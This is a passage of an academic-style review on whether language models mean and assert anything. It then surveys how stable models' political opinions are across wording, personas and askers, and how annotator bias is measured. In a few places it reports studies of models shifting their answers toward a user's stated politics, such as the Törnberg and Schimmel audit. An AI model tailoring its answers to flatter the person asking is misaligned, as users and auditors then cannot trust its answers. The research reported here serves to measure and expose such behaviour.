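To support the first premise, Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe a woman called Sita who sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying mammal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment and assumes she means that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would still judge what she said to be false, because she meant the animal. They then generalise from ambiguous words to all words. Any set of marks could belong to infinitely many possible languages, so something about the speaker has to connect the marks to the conventions of one of them. The speaker's intention needn't be conscious or easy to put into words. It is enough that Sita's thought about a flying mammal explains why she spoke.

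They base the second premise on how models work. A model processes numbered tokens, which often don't correspond to words, and "bat" gets the same number and vector (a list of numbers that the network computes with) whether it means the animal or the sports equipment. Training rewards the model for predicting tokens, so if the model intends anything, it intends to predict the next token.

Most replies are objections to the first premise. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a speaker can borrow a word's reference from a community. Someone whose only information about the mathematician Peano is a false claim from a bad website can still use his name to talk about him, so a model trained on people's use of the name may be able to do so too. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that borrowing requires an intention to use the word as others do. In an example they take from Saul Kripke, a person who hears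 the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark has not borrowed its reference. Cappelen and Dever argue that reference doesn't require intentions, and that a name can refer to whatever was the dominant causal source of the information the system received in training. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that, on this view, a chatbot telling a customer called Muhammad his credit score might be referring to a famous boxer.

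Another reply is that the meaning of a word such as "and" lies in the inferences people draw with it, and that a model can follow the same pattern. Hattiangadi and Schoubye point out that an electrical circuit can follow it too, without meaning anything. Lederman and Mahowald compare a model with a photocopier. A photocopy of *Silent Spring* is meaningful because Rachel Carson meant something, although the copier intends nothing. But a model, unlike a photocopier, produces new texts. Hattiangadi and Schoubye add that if every English word had meant something else while the statistical patterns stayed the same, training would have produced the same model.

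The second premise looks more vulnerable. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's claim about "bat" holds only for the first step of processing. Later layers of the network adjust each token's vector based on the tokens around it, so "bat" after "the cave was home to a" and "bat" after "the cricketer picked up his" end up with different vectors, which affects what the model writes next. This comes close to their own description of an implicit intention as a connection from an internal representation to behaviour. They could reply that the vectors represent only patterns among words, never animals. That may be true, but the way a model splits text into tokens doesn't establish it.

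Even if the argument succeeds, a model can still have a stable slant. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that readers give outputs an "ersatz meaning" by pretending that a competent speaker produced them, as someone might read a sentence in the trail an ant leaves in the sand. Researchers can count how often the outputs, read this way, favour one side. A model annotator's rating of 2 depends even less on what the model intends, because the user has already defined 2 in the prompt. But if a model's words mean nothing, it has put forward no view that it could own or defend.

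### Answering for a view

Showing that a model's statements have meaning would not show that the model holds the views they express. Poibeau observes in *Factuality Beyond Reference in LLMs* that a model may refer to things successfully and still produce false or unstable statements about them, which leaves open who is committed to those statements.

People normally commit themselves to a claim by asserting it. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, take seriously the idea that chatbots do this too. Chatbots switch between stating facts, asking questions and telling stories. Unlike a clock or a recorded message, they can often defend, explain or retract a statement when a user challenges it.

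Butlin and Viebahn think an asserter must also be open to sanction, which means that others keep track of its credibility, it is sensitive to their doing so, and losing credibility is bad for it. They imagine a thermometer that cleans and recalibrates itself after enough presses of a button for reporting wrong readings. Its users keep track of its accuracy and it responds, but a bad reputation does it no harm, and it seems wrong to say that it asserts the temperature. Butlin and Viebahn think current chatbots are in the same position, because there is little reason to believe that a chatbot is conscious or cares about anything.

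Others reach this conclusion without relying on harm to the speaker. In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow and colleagues (2025) follow the philosopher Robert Brandom in treating assertion as an action that requires moral agency, so a machine that can't be responsible for its actions can't be accountable for its claims. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) argues that asserting requires the ability to pass on knowledge as a cooperative speaker does, and that this takes "discursive respect", which present models are incapable of. Murray-Rust and colleagues describe the result as "assertion without asserter". A user relies on a chatbot's statement much as they would on a colleague's, but nobody has vouched for it.

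Miller (2023) argues in *Holding Large Language Models to Account* that if models can make real scientific contributions, they can also be systematically wrong and responsible for their errors. But being systematically wrong isn't enough for responsibility, since a badly adjusted scale consistently misreads weights and isn't responsible for its errors.

Perhaps someone else can answer for what a chatbot says. Williams and Bayne discuss a proposal by Nickel, who compares machine speech to a father sending his eight-year-old daughter to the shop for flour. He makes the request, even though she says the words. Williams and Bayne object that a chatbot often has no one in the father's place. The company that released it didn't send it to tell this user that abortion is permissible, and may never learn that it did. A company can still accept liability for sentences it didn't foresee, as employers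 do for their staff, but that wouldn't make the chatbot answerable. Williams and Bayne settle on "proto-assertion", an intermediate category suggested by the way the ability to assert develops. Löhr (2025), in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, sees a starker choice between denying that chatbots speak at all and broadening our notion of responsibility.

*Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models grasp what an assertion commits a speaker to. It uses Moore's paradox, in which a sentence such as "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" could be true, yet nobody can sensibly assert it, because asserting that it is raining implies that one believes it. The researchers built such sentences from 200 propositions and tested 12 models: Claude Haiku 5.5 and eleven open-weight models from the Qwen3.5, Gemma 4 and K2-Horizon families. The models largely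 recognised that the sentences were odd. They also accepted them more often when the speaker was reading the first half aloud from a worksheet, by an average of 53 percentage points with reasoning on and 40 with it off.

That looks like an understanding of what speakers commit themselves to. Zheng and colleagues then asked each model what it could say in various states of evidence and belief, and separately which of those states a speaker might be in after saying a given sentence. The answers didn't match. In some states, the models would not say the paradoxical sentence themselves but thought another speaker might. In their written reasoning, they often named the paradox and applied a rule about it. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models had learned the paradox as a fact about sentences rather than as a requirement on speakers. Even a model that passed would have shown only that it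 understood commitment, not that it was committed to anything itself.

### One label from one person

The annotator who rated the football post 5 clearly seems to have a perspective, but the label alone doesn't establish that. It can't show a slant, because a slant is a tendency over many texts and the 5 could have been entered by mistake. It also can't show that the annotator's judgment is stable, since the same person might choose 3 tomorrow.

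Annotators have beliefs, but their labels may not express them. Someone applying a company's written policy can sensibly say "This post is offensive, but I don't believe it is", meaning that it meets the company's criteria but not their own, much like the speaker reading from the worksheet. Even a sincere personal rating can be misleading, since an annotator may rate a joke 5 for offensiveness at work and laugh at it in the pub. Schwitzgebel (2008), in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, discusses people who sincerely say that the races are intellectually equal but often act and react as if they thought otherwise. He regards them as in-between cases, because it isn't quite right to say either that they believe it or that they don't.

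Annotators differ most from present models in that they own their judgments. An annotator who gives a rating of 5 can defend or withdraw it when challenged, with their reputation and perhaps their pay at stake. The dataset records the number but not the annotator's commitment to it. A model's ten thousand ratings can be better evidence of a stable slant than a single human label. To learn whether the 5 expresses a perspective, a researcher would need more labels from the same annotator or a conversation with them.

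## The opinions models express, and how stable they are

A chatbot with no memory of earlier conversations starts afresh each time, so researchers can test whether its answer stays the same when they repeat a question, reword it or change who appears to be asking. Asking a human annotator the same question a hundred times would be less informative, because the answers would mostly reflect the annotator's patience.

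### Ways of asking

Most studies give the model a survey question with a list of options and record the one it picks. The answers are easy to score and can be compared with those of thousands of people who have answered the same questions, but hardly anyone uses a chatbot to fill in surveys. Asking for a short essay on rent control is closer to ordinary use, though someone has to judge which side the essay takes. Researchers can also use paired prompts, asking for the best case for rent control and the best case against it, and compare the replies, which works even if the model never states an opinion. Or they can study real conversations, in which people argue back, mention their jobs and bring up politics in passing. Companies hold most of those records, and because different people ask different things, it is hard to tell whether a slant in the replies comes from the model or from the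 questions.

The opinions models appear to hold depend partly on how they are measured. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found that models responded differently to the same political statements when they could write freely than when they had to choose an option. Open-ended answers are also harder to score. Researchers often use a model to grade them, and when *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compared such grades with human ratings of 100 responses, the correlation was 0.63. Grading that noisy could make a model's position seem to change between the two formats even if it stayed the same.

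### Whose answers the models' answers resemble

Much of this work follows the approach of Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* They compiled OpinionQA, a set of 1,498 multiple-choice questions from polls by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. Because Pew records its respondents' characteristics, they could compare the answers of nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with those of 60 groups of Americans, such as Democrats or people aged 65 and over.

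They didn't ask for a single answer. They read off the probability that the model gave to each answer letter as the next token, and treated these probabilities as the model's distribution of opinion. To compare it with a group's distribution, they used the Wasserstein distance, which is the least amount of moving that turns one distribution into the other, counting how many steps along the scale each share has to travel. For a question with N options,

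alignment = 1 − distance / (N − 1)

and the overall score is the average over all questions. Suppose 40 per cent of a group choose A, 30 per cent B, 20 per cent C and 10 per cent D, while the model puts all its probability on B. The people at A and C have to move one step and those at D two, so the distance is 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.8, and alignment is 1 − 0.8/3, or 0.73. The model loses marks for leaving out the group's disagreements, although B is the group's middle answer.

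On most topics, the models matched the American public about as closely as Democrats match Republicans on climate change. Each of the 60 groups was closer to the public as a whole than any model was. Models trained on human feedback were closer than base models to liberal, educated and wealthy respondents, and one of them, text-davinci-003, gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99 per cent. The same model, however, expressed conservative views on religion. All nine models matched older, widowed and Mormon respondents poorly. Santurkar and colleagues don't regard the models as having opinions of their own, only as reflecting those of the people who shaped them.

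Those models are now several generations old. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026), a study from Ghent University, tested ten newer configurations: GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, three Claude models, two DeepSeek models, Mistral Large, and Mistral Medium 3.5 at two reasoning settings. The researchers asked each one 47 questions from the European Social Survey, repeating each question 20 times, and compared its most common answer with the answers of 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel. To measure alignment with one person on one question, they divided the gap between the two answers by the number of options and subtracted the result from 1.

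On the questions that every model answered, average alignment ranged from 0.581 for GPT-5.5 and one of the Mistral configurations to 0.745 for Claude Opus 4.7. Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large, the two highest scorers, tend to choose the middle of the scale, which can raise a model's score even if it doesn't share people's views. If three people answer 2, 5 and 8 on a scale from 0 to 10, a model that answers 5 misses by two points on average, compared with three points for a model that answers 8.

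The differences between groups were smaller than those between models, but they followed much the same pattern in most models. People with more education, higher incomes and white-collar jobs were closer to the models, and religious people were further away. Protestants scored 0.051 higher than Muslims and Eastern Orthodox Christians, the widest gap for any demographic attribute. Sweden scored 0.090 higher than Bulgaria, which on a question with eleven options would put a typical Bulgarian about one point further from the models than a typical Swede. Women scored less than 0.01 higher than men.

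Wightman and colleagues then reweighted each country's respondents to give every country a similar demographic mix, and the national differences hardly changed. Country and 15 demographic attributes together accounted for 28 to 43 per cent of the variation in individuals' alignment, depending on the model, so most of the variation was related to something else about the person.

The choice of questions may explain part of the pattern. Several concern gay and lesbian rights or gender equality, on which most of the models either refuse to answer or favour equal rights, which lowers the scores of groups with many traditional members. The researchers also used only English and a single wording. Even with the wording fixed, DeepSeek V4 gave the same answer all 20 times on only 15 per cent of the questions it answered, compared with 77 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. Taking the most common answer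 hides this variation, much as majority voting hides disagreement among annotators. The differences between groups remained when Wightman and colleagues accounted for the variation, although the absolute scores changed considerably.

### Splitting up the variation

A model's answers can vary with the topic, the wording of the question, other context such as who is asking, and sampling noise, which is the randomness in picking each token. To separate these sources, researchers change one at a time and measure the variance it produces. Topic variance is the variance of the average answers to different issues. Wording variance is how much the average answer to one issue varies across rephrasings, and context variance is how much it varies across contexts. Noise is the variance that remains when the model gets an identical prompt repeatedly. If the effects of wording and context don't depend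 on each other, the four variances add up to the total.

In this invented example, two chatbots rate their agreement with two statements from 1 to 7. Each cell gives the average answers to two wordings of the statement.

| Statement | Asker | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The minimum wage should rise | Says nothing about politics | 5.5 and 6.5 | 5.5 and 6.5 |
| The minimum wage should rise | Says they are conservative | 4.5 and 5.5 | 1.5 and 2.5 |
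| Company taxes should fall | Says nothing about politics | 1.5 and 2.5 | 1.5 and 2.5 |
| Company taxes should fall | Says they are conservative | 2.5 and 3.5 | 5.5 and 6.5 |

Suppose each answer splits evenly between the two nearest whole numbers on repeats. The noise variance is then 0.25 for both chatbots. The wording variance is also 0.25 for both. Chatbot A averages 5.5 on the minimum wage and 2.5 on company taxes, which gives a topic variance of 2.25. Its context variance is 0.25, so topic accounts for 75 per cent of the total variance of 3. Chatbot B averages 4 on both statements, so its topic variance is zero. Its context variance is 4, which is 89 per cent of its total variance of 4.5. A researcher who never mentioned the asker's politics would see only the first and third rows, where the chatbots are identical, and would calculate a topic share of 89 per cent for both.

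Chatbot A has a stable slant on these two issues, but chatbot B does not. A rough threshold for stability can be based on how easily an answer crosses the neutral point, 4. If d is the distance of each issue's average from 4, and s is the standard deviation that wording and context produce around that average, then few changes of wording or asker will move the answer to the other side when d is at least 2s. Topic variance, d², is then at least four times s², or at least 80 per cent of the variation left after averaging the repeats. Chatbot A just passes, because its topic variance is 2.25 out of a total of 2.75, or 82 per cent.

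A general slant requires both a large topic share and answers that fall on the same side across many issues. A chatbot that agreed with raising the minimum wage and disagreed just as firmly with stricter gun laws would have the same topic share as A, but it would have no general slant because it would lean left on one issue and right on the other.

*Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025) sets out a general version of this split without a separate term for context. Huang, Padó and Weeber (2026) apply it to politics in *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance*. They gave four small open-weight models 239 policy statements, along with versions that had different grammar but the same meaning, such as "It is the vaccination certificate that organizers of events should be able to request". On a seven-point scale, two answers from Gemma 3 12B typically differed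 by 1.6 to 1.75 points when the topics were different, by 0.5 to 0.9 when only the grammar was different, and by less than half a point when the statements were identical. Variance is proportional to the square of these differences, so topic accounted for roughly 70 to 90 per cent of the total. That is around the threshold, but Huang and colleagues didn't vary the asker.

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) use a stricter comparison in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*. They put ten questions from international values surveys to 12 models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and several small open-weight ones. For each model and question, they added the standard deviation across repeats to the standard deviation across 30 versions of the instructions, and divided the sum by the standard deviation between models. In 49 of 117 cases the ratio was above 1, meaning that noise and wording changed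 the model's answer more than models typically differ from one another. The ratio was above 1 on six of the ten questions for GPT-4o and on none for the far smaller Qwen2.5-3B.

That is a good reason to distrust rankings that place one model slightly nearer to Sweden than another, but a weaker reason to doubt that the models share a slant. If every model rated homosexuality 9 or 10 out of 10 for justifiability, the models would differ so little that small variations in each one's answers would be enough to fail the test, yet all of them would be more permissive than many national populations. Nguyen and Ahmad did find a shared slant. All ten models that answered enough questions to be scored fell on the half of a well-known map of national values that emphasises self-expression over survival. They also point out that their ratio tests only reliability. A model could give perfectly repeatable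 answers unrelated to what the survey measures in people.

### Rewording the question

The best-known demonstration of instability uses the Political Compass, an online quiz of 62 statements that places people on a left-right economic scale and a libertarian-authoritarian social scale. It has no neutral option. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger and colleagues gave it to ten models of the time. When the prompt didn't tell them to choose an option, all ten often failed to pick one, usually replying that an AI has no personal opinions. Most earlier studies had avoided this by forcing a choice. Röttger and colleagues tried several ways to force one, including telling the model that the user would otherwise lose their job, and which methods worked varied widely between models.

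They also reworded the opening question. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts" and disagreed when asked for its "view". It contradicted itself in this way on 23 of the 62 statements, and Mistral 7B on 14. Each model's overall position moved by more than the distance the quiz's makers put between Joe Biden and Donald Trump in 2020. But both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart, so the direction of their slant was much more stable than its size.

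More recent models seem steadier. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) gave seven models three political quizzes, using ten neutral openings adapted from Röttger and colleagues. Differences between models explained 90 to 98 per cent of the variance in scores, and wording explained less than 2 per cent. Averaging over a whole quiz makes scores steadier because reversals on single statements partly cancel out. However, in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, Kamal, Prakash and colleagues found that phrasing could shift the scores significantly, while the usual text-generation settings had minimal effect.

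### Changing the part or the audience

Murray-Rust and colleagues' figure of about 90 per cent for the effect of framing comes from *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, by Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026). Bućan and colleagues put 70 quiz statements to seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and collected 63,700 answers. The framing explained 88 per cent of the variance on the economic axis and 93 per cent on the axis from progress to tradition. Differences between models explained less than 3 per cent on either axis. This seems to be the opposite of Sakhawat and colleagues' result.

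"Framing" here means a description of an ideological character, 70 to 250 words long, placed in the model's instructions and written in phrases such as "You believe", rather than a change of wording. The twelve characters ranged from moderates to a "Hardline Social Authoritarian". Bućan and colleagues acknowledge that framing's high share of the variance is partly built in, because they designed the characters to span the political spectrum. The results show that these models can take on almost any political role, but not that their ordinary answers are unstable. Sakhawat and colleagues changed the wording and left the role alone, so the two sets of percentages don't conflict, since a share of variance depends on what the researchers chose to vary.

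When not asked to play a character, six of the seven models landed in the left-progressive quadrant. The quiz has a neutral option, however, and the models differed widely in how often they chose it. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite chose it for 6 per cent of its answers and Qwen3.6 Max Preview for 82 per cent, so describing Qwen as left-wing on this evidence means relying on the remaining 18 per cent of its answers.

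Changing the user's stated politics, while leaving the model's role alone, casts more doubt on the idea of a stable slant. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) put 500 Pew questions that strongly divide Democrats from Republicans to six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. By default, each model's answers were closer to those of Democrats on 70 to 77 per cent of the questions. Adding "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question" lowered the share to between 14 and 43 per cent. A matching sentence from a progressive Democrat raised it only to between 85 and 93 per cent.

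Törnberg and Schimmel suspect that the models assume an asker is on the left unless told otherwise. When asked which answer the asker would want to hear, with no information about that person, the models named the Democrats' preferred option 75 per cent of the time, not far below the 87 per cent for a declared progressive. This fits the suspicion, but a model that favoured that option anyway might also attribute it to the asker. The added sentence is also ambiguous, since a model could read "As a conservative Republican" as an instruction about how to answer. That can't fully explain the sentence's effect, because describing the askers as researchers from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, had a smaller effect in the same direction.

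Other tests also show that a user's politics affect models' answers. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), the user's stated ideology shifted answers more than any other biographical detail in every model tested. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) paired users of every political orientation with both progressive and conservative positions, and the user's orientation affected the model's response even when the position was the same. The effect of language is harder to isolate. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compares models' answers to the official versions of the Political Compass in different languages, but warns that differences could come from the translations rather than the model.

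Many models lean left when the user has said nothing about politics, and this lean often remains when the question is reworded. It can shrink or reverse when the user reveals an opposing view.

### Values and worldviews

Political quizzes cover only some of what people disagree about. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models and compared the answers with those of about 95,000 respondents to the World Values Survey. They placed both on ten dimensions from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, such as power, tradition and self-direction. Most models were further from their nearest country than any two countries were from each other. The models also clustered tightly, and 11 of the 21 the researchers describe in detail varied less in their answers than the people of any country did. This last comparison is uneven because it sets one model's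 repeated answers against the answers of many different people.

Zhang and colleagues argue that models "swing" between answers, but around a "rigid" core. Their opening experiment is a poor test of values. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 predicted which emoji belonged with a tweet, five times per tweet. Predictions were inconsistent for more than half of the tweets, and the models' most frequent predictions were often wrong. The correct answer was the emoji the tweet's author had used, so a wrong prediction is a mistake about someone else's choice, which a person with settled values could also make. The survey comparison is more relevant, but it supports a shared slant more directly than a fixed core inside each model.

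The survey by Lopez-Sola and colleagues asked eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, about more basic assumptions. Each model's ratings of whether the world is good, safe, enticing and alive varied little over ten rounds. On a second questionnaire, the models agreed on about half of 119 possible positions on matters such as human nature and the source of morality. They disagreed on collectivism, for example, which only DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B endorsed.

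Lopez-Sola and colleagues then gave the models one-sentence identities. "You are a philosopher" didn't change the basic ratings and shifted only a few of the other positions. "You are a tax accountant" changed more, including a shift towards respect for hierarchy, and an identity as a tax accountant who helps clients evade taxes changed the most. A 171-word prompt about mindfulness and boundless care shifted more than half of the positions, mostly towards the outlook it described. So a change of context doesn't always change the answers much. The effect seems greatest when the context itself contains views on the subject of the question.

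### The companies' own tests

OpenAI and Anthropic each published a method for measuring political slant in 2025. OpenAI's uses about 500 prompts on 100 topics, written from viewpoints ranging from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A model grades each reply for five faults: dismissing the user's viewpoint, inflaming it, stating a political opinion as the chatbot's own, covering one side more fully than the other, and refusing without good reason. Anthropic's uses 1,350 pairs of prompts that request the same kind of help but are written from opposing political viewpoints. A model judges whether the two replies are equally good, whether they acknowledge opposing views, and whether the chatbot refused.

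Both methods are closer to ordinary use than a quiz, and both vary the user's side, which most surveys don't. But if a chatbot flatters conservatives and progressives equally, its paired replies may look even-handed, though OpenAI's penalty for inflaming the user's views should catch some of this. Comparing two replies also won't expose an assumption they share, even if neither side's critics would accept it. A grader with the same slant as the chatbot may not notice the slant. Both methods also need a standard of even-handedness, and *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that "political bias" can't be well defined because political neutrality isn't well defined.

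OpenAI also applied its method to a sample of real traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01 per cent of all ChatGPT replies showed signs of political bias. Most ChatGPT replies are about non-political subjects such as recipes, code and homework. If one reply in a thousand were about politics, 0.01 per cent of all replies would equal a tenth of the political ones.

Sakhawat and colleagues had 26 models rate the political leaning of 1,063 news articles. A model's position on the quizzes did not significantly predict its errors, so none of these scores can replace testing a model as an annotator.

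### People change their answers too

Survey researchers found that people's answers were unstable long before they began surveying language models. In 1964 the American political scientist Philip Converse reported on voters who had been asked the same questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On whether the government should leave things like electric power and housing to private business, only about 65% took the same side in successive interviews, compared with the 50% expected if everyone had answered at random. If each person either had a fixed opinion or answered at random, about 30% had a fixed opinion. Converse concluded that many respondents had no real opinion on such issues and made up an answer to be polite.

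Christopher Achen replied in 1975 that vague questions caused much of the instability, and that people's underlying attitudes were fairly steady once one allowed for measurement error. John Zaller and Stanley Feldman proposed in 1992 that most people have conflicting considerations about an issue and base their answers on whichever come to mind. On that account, a person has something like a distribution of answers, and the question helps determine which one they give.

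Wording can have large effects on people's answers too. In a 1941 American experiment, 62 per cent of respondents said that the country should not "allow" public speeches against democracy, but only 46 per cent of a similar sample said that it should "forbid" them. People also answer differently depending on who seems to be asking. Törnberg and Schimmel compare their results with these long-established interviewer effects.

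So the fact that rewording changes some of a model's answers doesn't show that it has no stable slant. The reversals that Törnberg and Schimmel found are harder to find in people. Converse's voters were inconsistent about electric power, but their attachment to a party was much steadier. Few committed Democrats would give mostly Republican answers because an interviewer mentioned being a Republican.

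People's answers also change over time, which affects how to read the alignment scores, because the people in these surveys normally answered each question only once. Suppose a person questioned again a month later changes their answers by an average of 1.5 points on scales from 0 to 10. By Wightman and colleagues' formula, that person's alignment with their own earlier answers is 1 − 1.5/11, or 0.86. A model's score of 0.745 should then be compared with 0.86 rather than 1.

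## Annotator bias and how it is measured

Two annotators can give different ratings for reasons that have little to do with their views. Suppose most annotators give the football post, "you people are animals lol", a 2 for offensiveness, and one gives it a 4. That annotator may have clicked the wrong number, misread the instructions, or rated every post more strictly than the others did. Or they may think offensiveness covers something the others leave out.

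### Four routes to the same rating

One rating doesn't show which of these happened, but the same person's ratings of other posts can. In this invented example, four annotators each give the football post a 4 for a different reason.

| Post | Most annotators | Slip | Scale read backwards | Stricter threshold | Wider concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Your team is rubbish | 1 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| You people are animals lol | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
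| Pack of wild dogs haha | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| You are a worthless idiot | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 3 |

The annotator who slipped would probably give the post a 2 on a second try. The one who read the scale backwards took 5 to mean "not at all offensive", and a sentence of explanation would fix their ratings. The strict annotator ranks the posts in the same order as the others but rates each one two points higher, so subtracting two points removes the disagreement. The annotator with the wider concept agrees with the majority about ordinary rudeness but not about the two posts that compare people to animals. This person thinks such comparisons degrade people whatever the tone, so neither a second try nor a clearer scale would change their ratings.

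A simple formula keeps these apart:

rating = the post's average + the annotator's usual deviation + the annotator's particular response to this post + slip

An annotator's strictness belongs in the second term and a different concept in the third, but the terms are hard to separate in practice. Distinguishing an annotator's particular response to a post from a slip requires repeated ratings or several posts of the same kind. An annotator with a wider concept also looks strict if the dataset contains many posts that bother them. For example, the annotator who objects to animal comparisons rates these four posts one point higher on average than the majority does.

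Careless mistakes count as annotator bias only if one group makes them more often than others, and always in the same direction. Misreading the instructions can also count. If the instructions confuse people who learned English as adults, their labels will differ as a group from other annotators' labels, even if their views are the same.

A slant can also come from the clients who order the labels. Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020), in *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, spent several weeks at two companies, in Buenos Aires and Sofia, where workers label images for clients. They found that the clients' categories and priorities, passed down through the hierarchy, strongly shaped the labels, and that people there mostly treated those categories as natural. Comparing annotators with one another can't detect this slant, because they all share it.

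### The purpose of the labels

The purpose of the labels determines whether the annotator with the wider concept has made a mistake. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles annotators can play when developers train a model on human preferences.

- Extension: annotators stand in for the designers, who have no time to judge every case themselves. The right answer is the one the designers would give, and they can overrule an annotator freely.
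- Evidence: annotators help the designers find something out. It may be a fact, such as whether a medical dose is correct, or it may be what a community believes or prefers.
- Authority: annotators have some right to decide how the system behaves because they represent the public. Their decision gives the designers a reason to act even if the designers think it wrong.

On the extension model, the rating of 4 is an error if the designers would have given a 2. If the labels are evidence about what a community finds offensive, the 4 shows that some members object, and correcting it would distort the evidence. On the authority model, the 4 is a vote, which the designers have no right to change.

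The role chosen for annotators should affect every later step. A question such as "Which best fits company policy?" suits extension, while "Would the community find this offensive?" calls for evidence about other people. Agreement measures such as kappa and alpha make sense when all the annotators are trying to find one answer, whether a fact or the designers' view. Coyne thinks these measures are unsuitable when annotators represent a divided public, since nobody should expect such a group to agree.

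Majority voting is also easier to defend for questions of fact. If five annotators judge independently and each is right 70 per cent of the time, the majority will be right about 84 per cent of the time. This argument does not apply if the aim is to learn how opinion divides, because majority voting discards the disagreement.

AI companies have selected annotators in different ways. Coyne quotes OpenAI researchers as saying that they were aligning InstructGPT, an early model trained on human preferences, to their own preferences. They treated less than 75 per cent agreement with their own labels as a reason to reject an applicant. In a 2022 project, Anthropic's researchers let crowd workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and did not filter them by agreement. An annotator with unusual but settled views might have failed OpenAI's selection but passed Anthropic's.

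Many projects never tell annotators which role they have. An instruction to check that answers are "helpful, truthful, and harmless" doesn't specify whether to apply company policy, community standards or their own judgement, so annotators who interpret it differently haven't misread it. Coyne calls the result fragmentation and suggests that it may partly explain why agreement is often low.

Authority is the hardest role to justify. Coyne accepts that a single annotator has no authority. A group might gain it if its members are a random or representative sample of the population and the designers agree to be bound by the group's judgments, but few paid crowds meet either condition. A company that presents its annotators as independent while controlling the results can also appear to have given up responsibility that it still has.

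For offensiveness, Coyne recommends treating labels as evidence about community standards. The designers still have to decide which community's standards to use. The supporters on the train and the platform's members as a whole may have different standards, so the football post could be acceptable by one and offensive by the other.

### Comparing two groups on the same posts

When nobody can supply correct answers, researchers can still measure how far one group's labels differ from another's. Giorgi, Cima and colleagues (2025), in *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations*, take the posts aimed at one kind of target, such as Muslims or gay people. They then pair each label from annotators who have some attribute, such as a high-school education, with each label that other annotators gave to the same post. In every pair, the group member saw the same amount of hate as the outsider,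 more, or less. Two numbers summarise the result:

intensity = (more − less) / (more + less)

prevalence = (more + less) / all pairs

Suppose that in 100 pairs of labels, the two labels are equal 70 times, and the group member's is higher 20 times and lower 10 times. Intensity measures how one-sided the differences are on a scale from −1 to 1, and here it is (20 − 10) / 30, or 0.33. Prevalence measures how common the differences are, which is 30 / 100, or 0.30. Their product, 0.10, is the group's net lean over all the pairs.

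Both numbers are needed. If 95 of 100 pairs are equal and the group member's label is higher in the other five, intensity is 1, the maximum, even though the labels rarely differ. If 40 pairs are equal and the other 60 are split evenly between higher and lower, intensity is zero, even though the labels differ in most pairs.

Giorgi and colleagues applied this to the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, in which 8,472 crowd workers gave 135,556 labels to posts from Twitter, Reddit and YouTube. The workers marked each post as hate, not hate or maybe, and most of them reported their age, gender, race, religion, sexuality, education, income and politics. Of 1,950 pairings of an annotator attribute with a target attribute, 900, or 46 per cent, showed a statistically significant difference, though most of these differences were mild. The same comparison gave 65 significant differences for a language model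 told to play these annotators.

Some groups tended to mark more or less hate than others across many targets. Teenagers and young adults generally marked less than other annotators, while middle-aged and older people marked more. Giorgi and colleagues suggest that younger people may be used to the language of social media. If so, the age difference mostly reflects different thresholds for calling a post hateful. Religious people also marked more hate than atheists, and people who had stopped at high school marked more than those with doctorates. Other differences depended on the target. Men generally marked less hate than others did, but more in posts aimed at gay people, with an intensity of 0.74.

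Annotators in these data were sometimes more sensitive to hate against their own group, but the effect was neither strong nor universal. The researchers could test for it on 29 attributes that both annotators and targets can have, and found significant differences between group members and outsiders for 16. Members saw more hate than outsiders did for ten of these attributes and less for the other six. Intensity was usually no greater than 0.25 in either direction, though the larger exceptions included transgender people, older people and Mormons.

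"More" and "less" here mean only more or less than other annotators. Giorgi and colleagues use "overestimate" and "underestimate", but add that a group that marks more hate against itself may be noticing something real that others miss.

A few heavily labelled posts can also dominate a result, because the method counts pairs of group members and outsiders. A post labelled by two group members and three outsiders contributes six pairs, while one labelled by 20 and 30 contributes 600. Some groups are so small that a few unusually strict people could make the whole group look strict. The corpus has 60 Mormon annotators and 59 non-binary ones, and each annotator labelled about 17 posts. The study also used a 10 per cent significance level, which is looser than the usual 5 per cent, although it corrected for the number of tests.

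### Beliefs and identities

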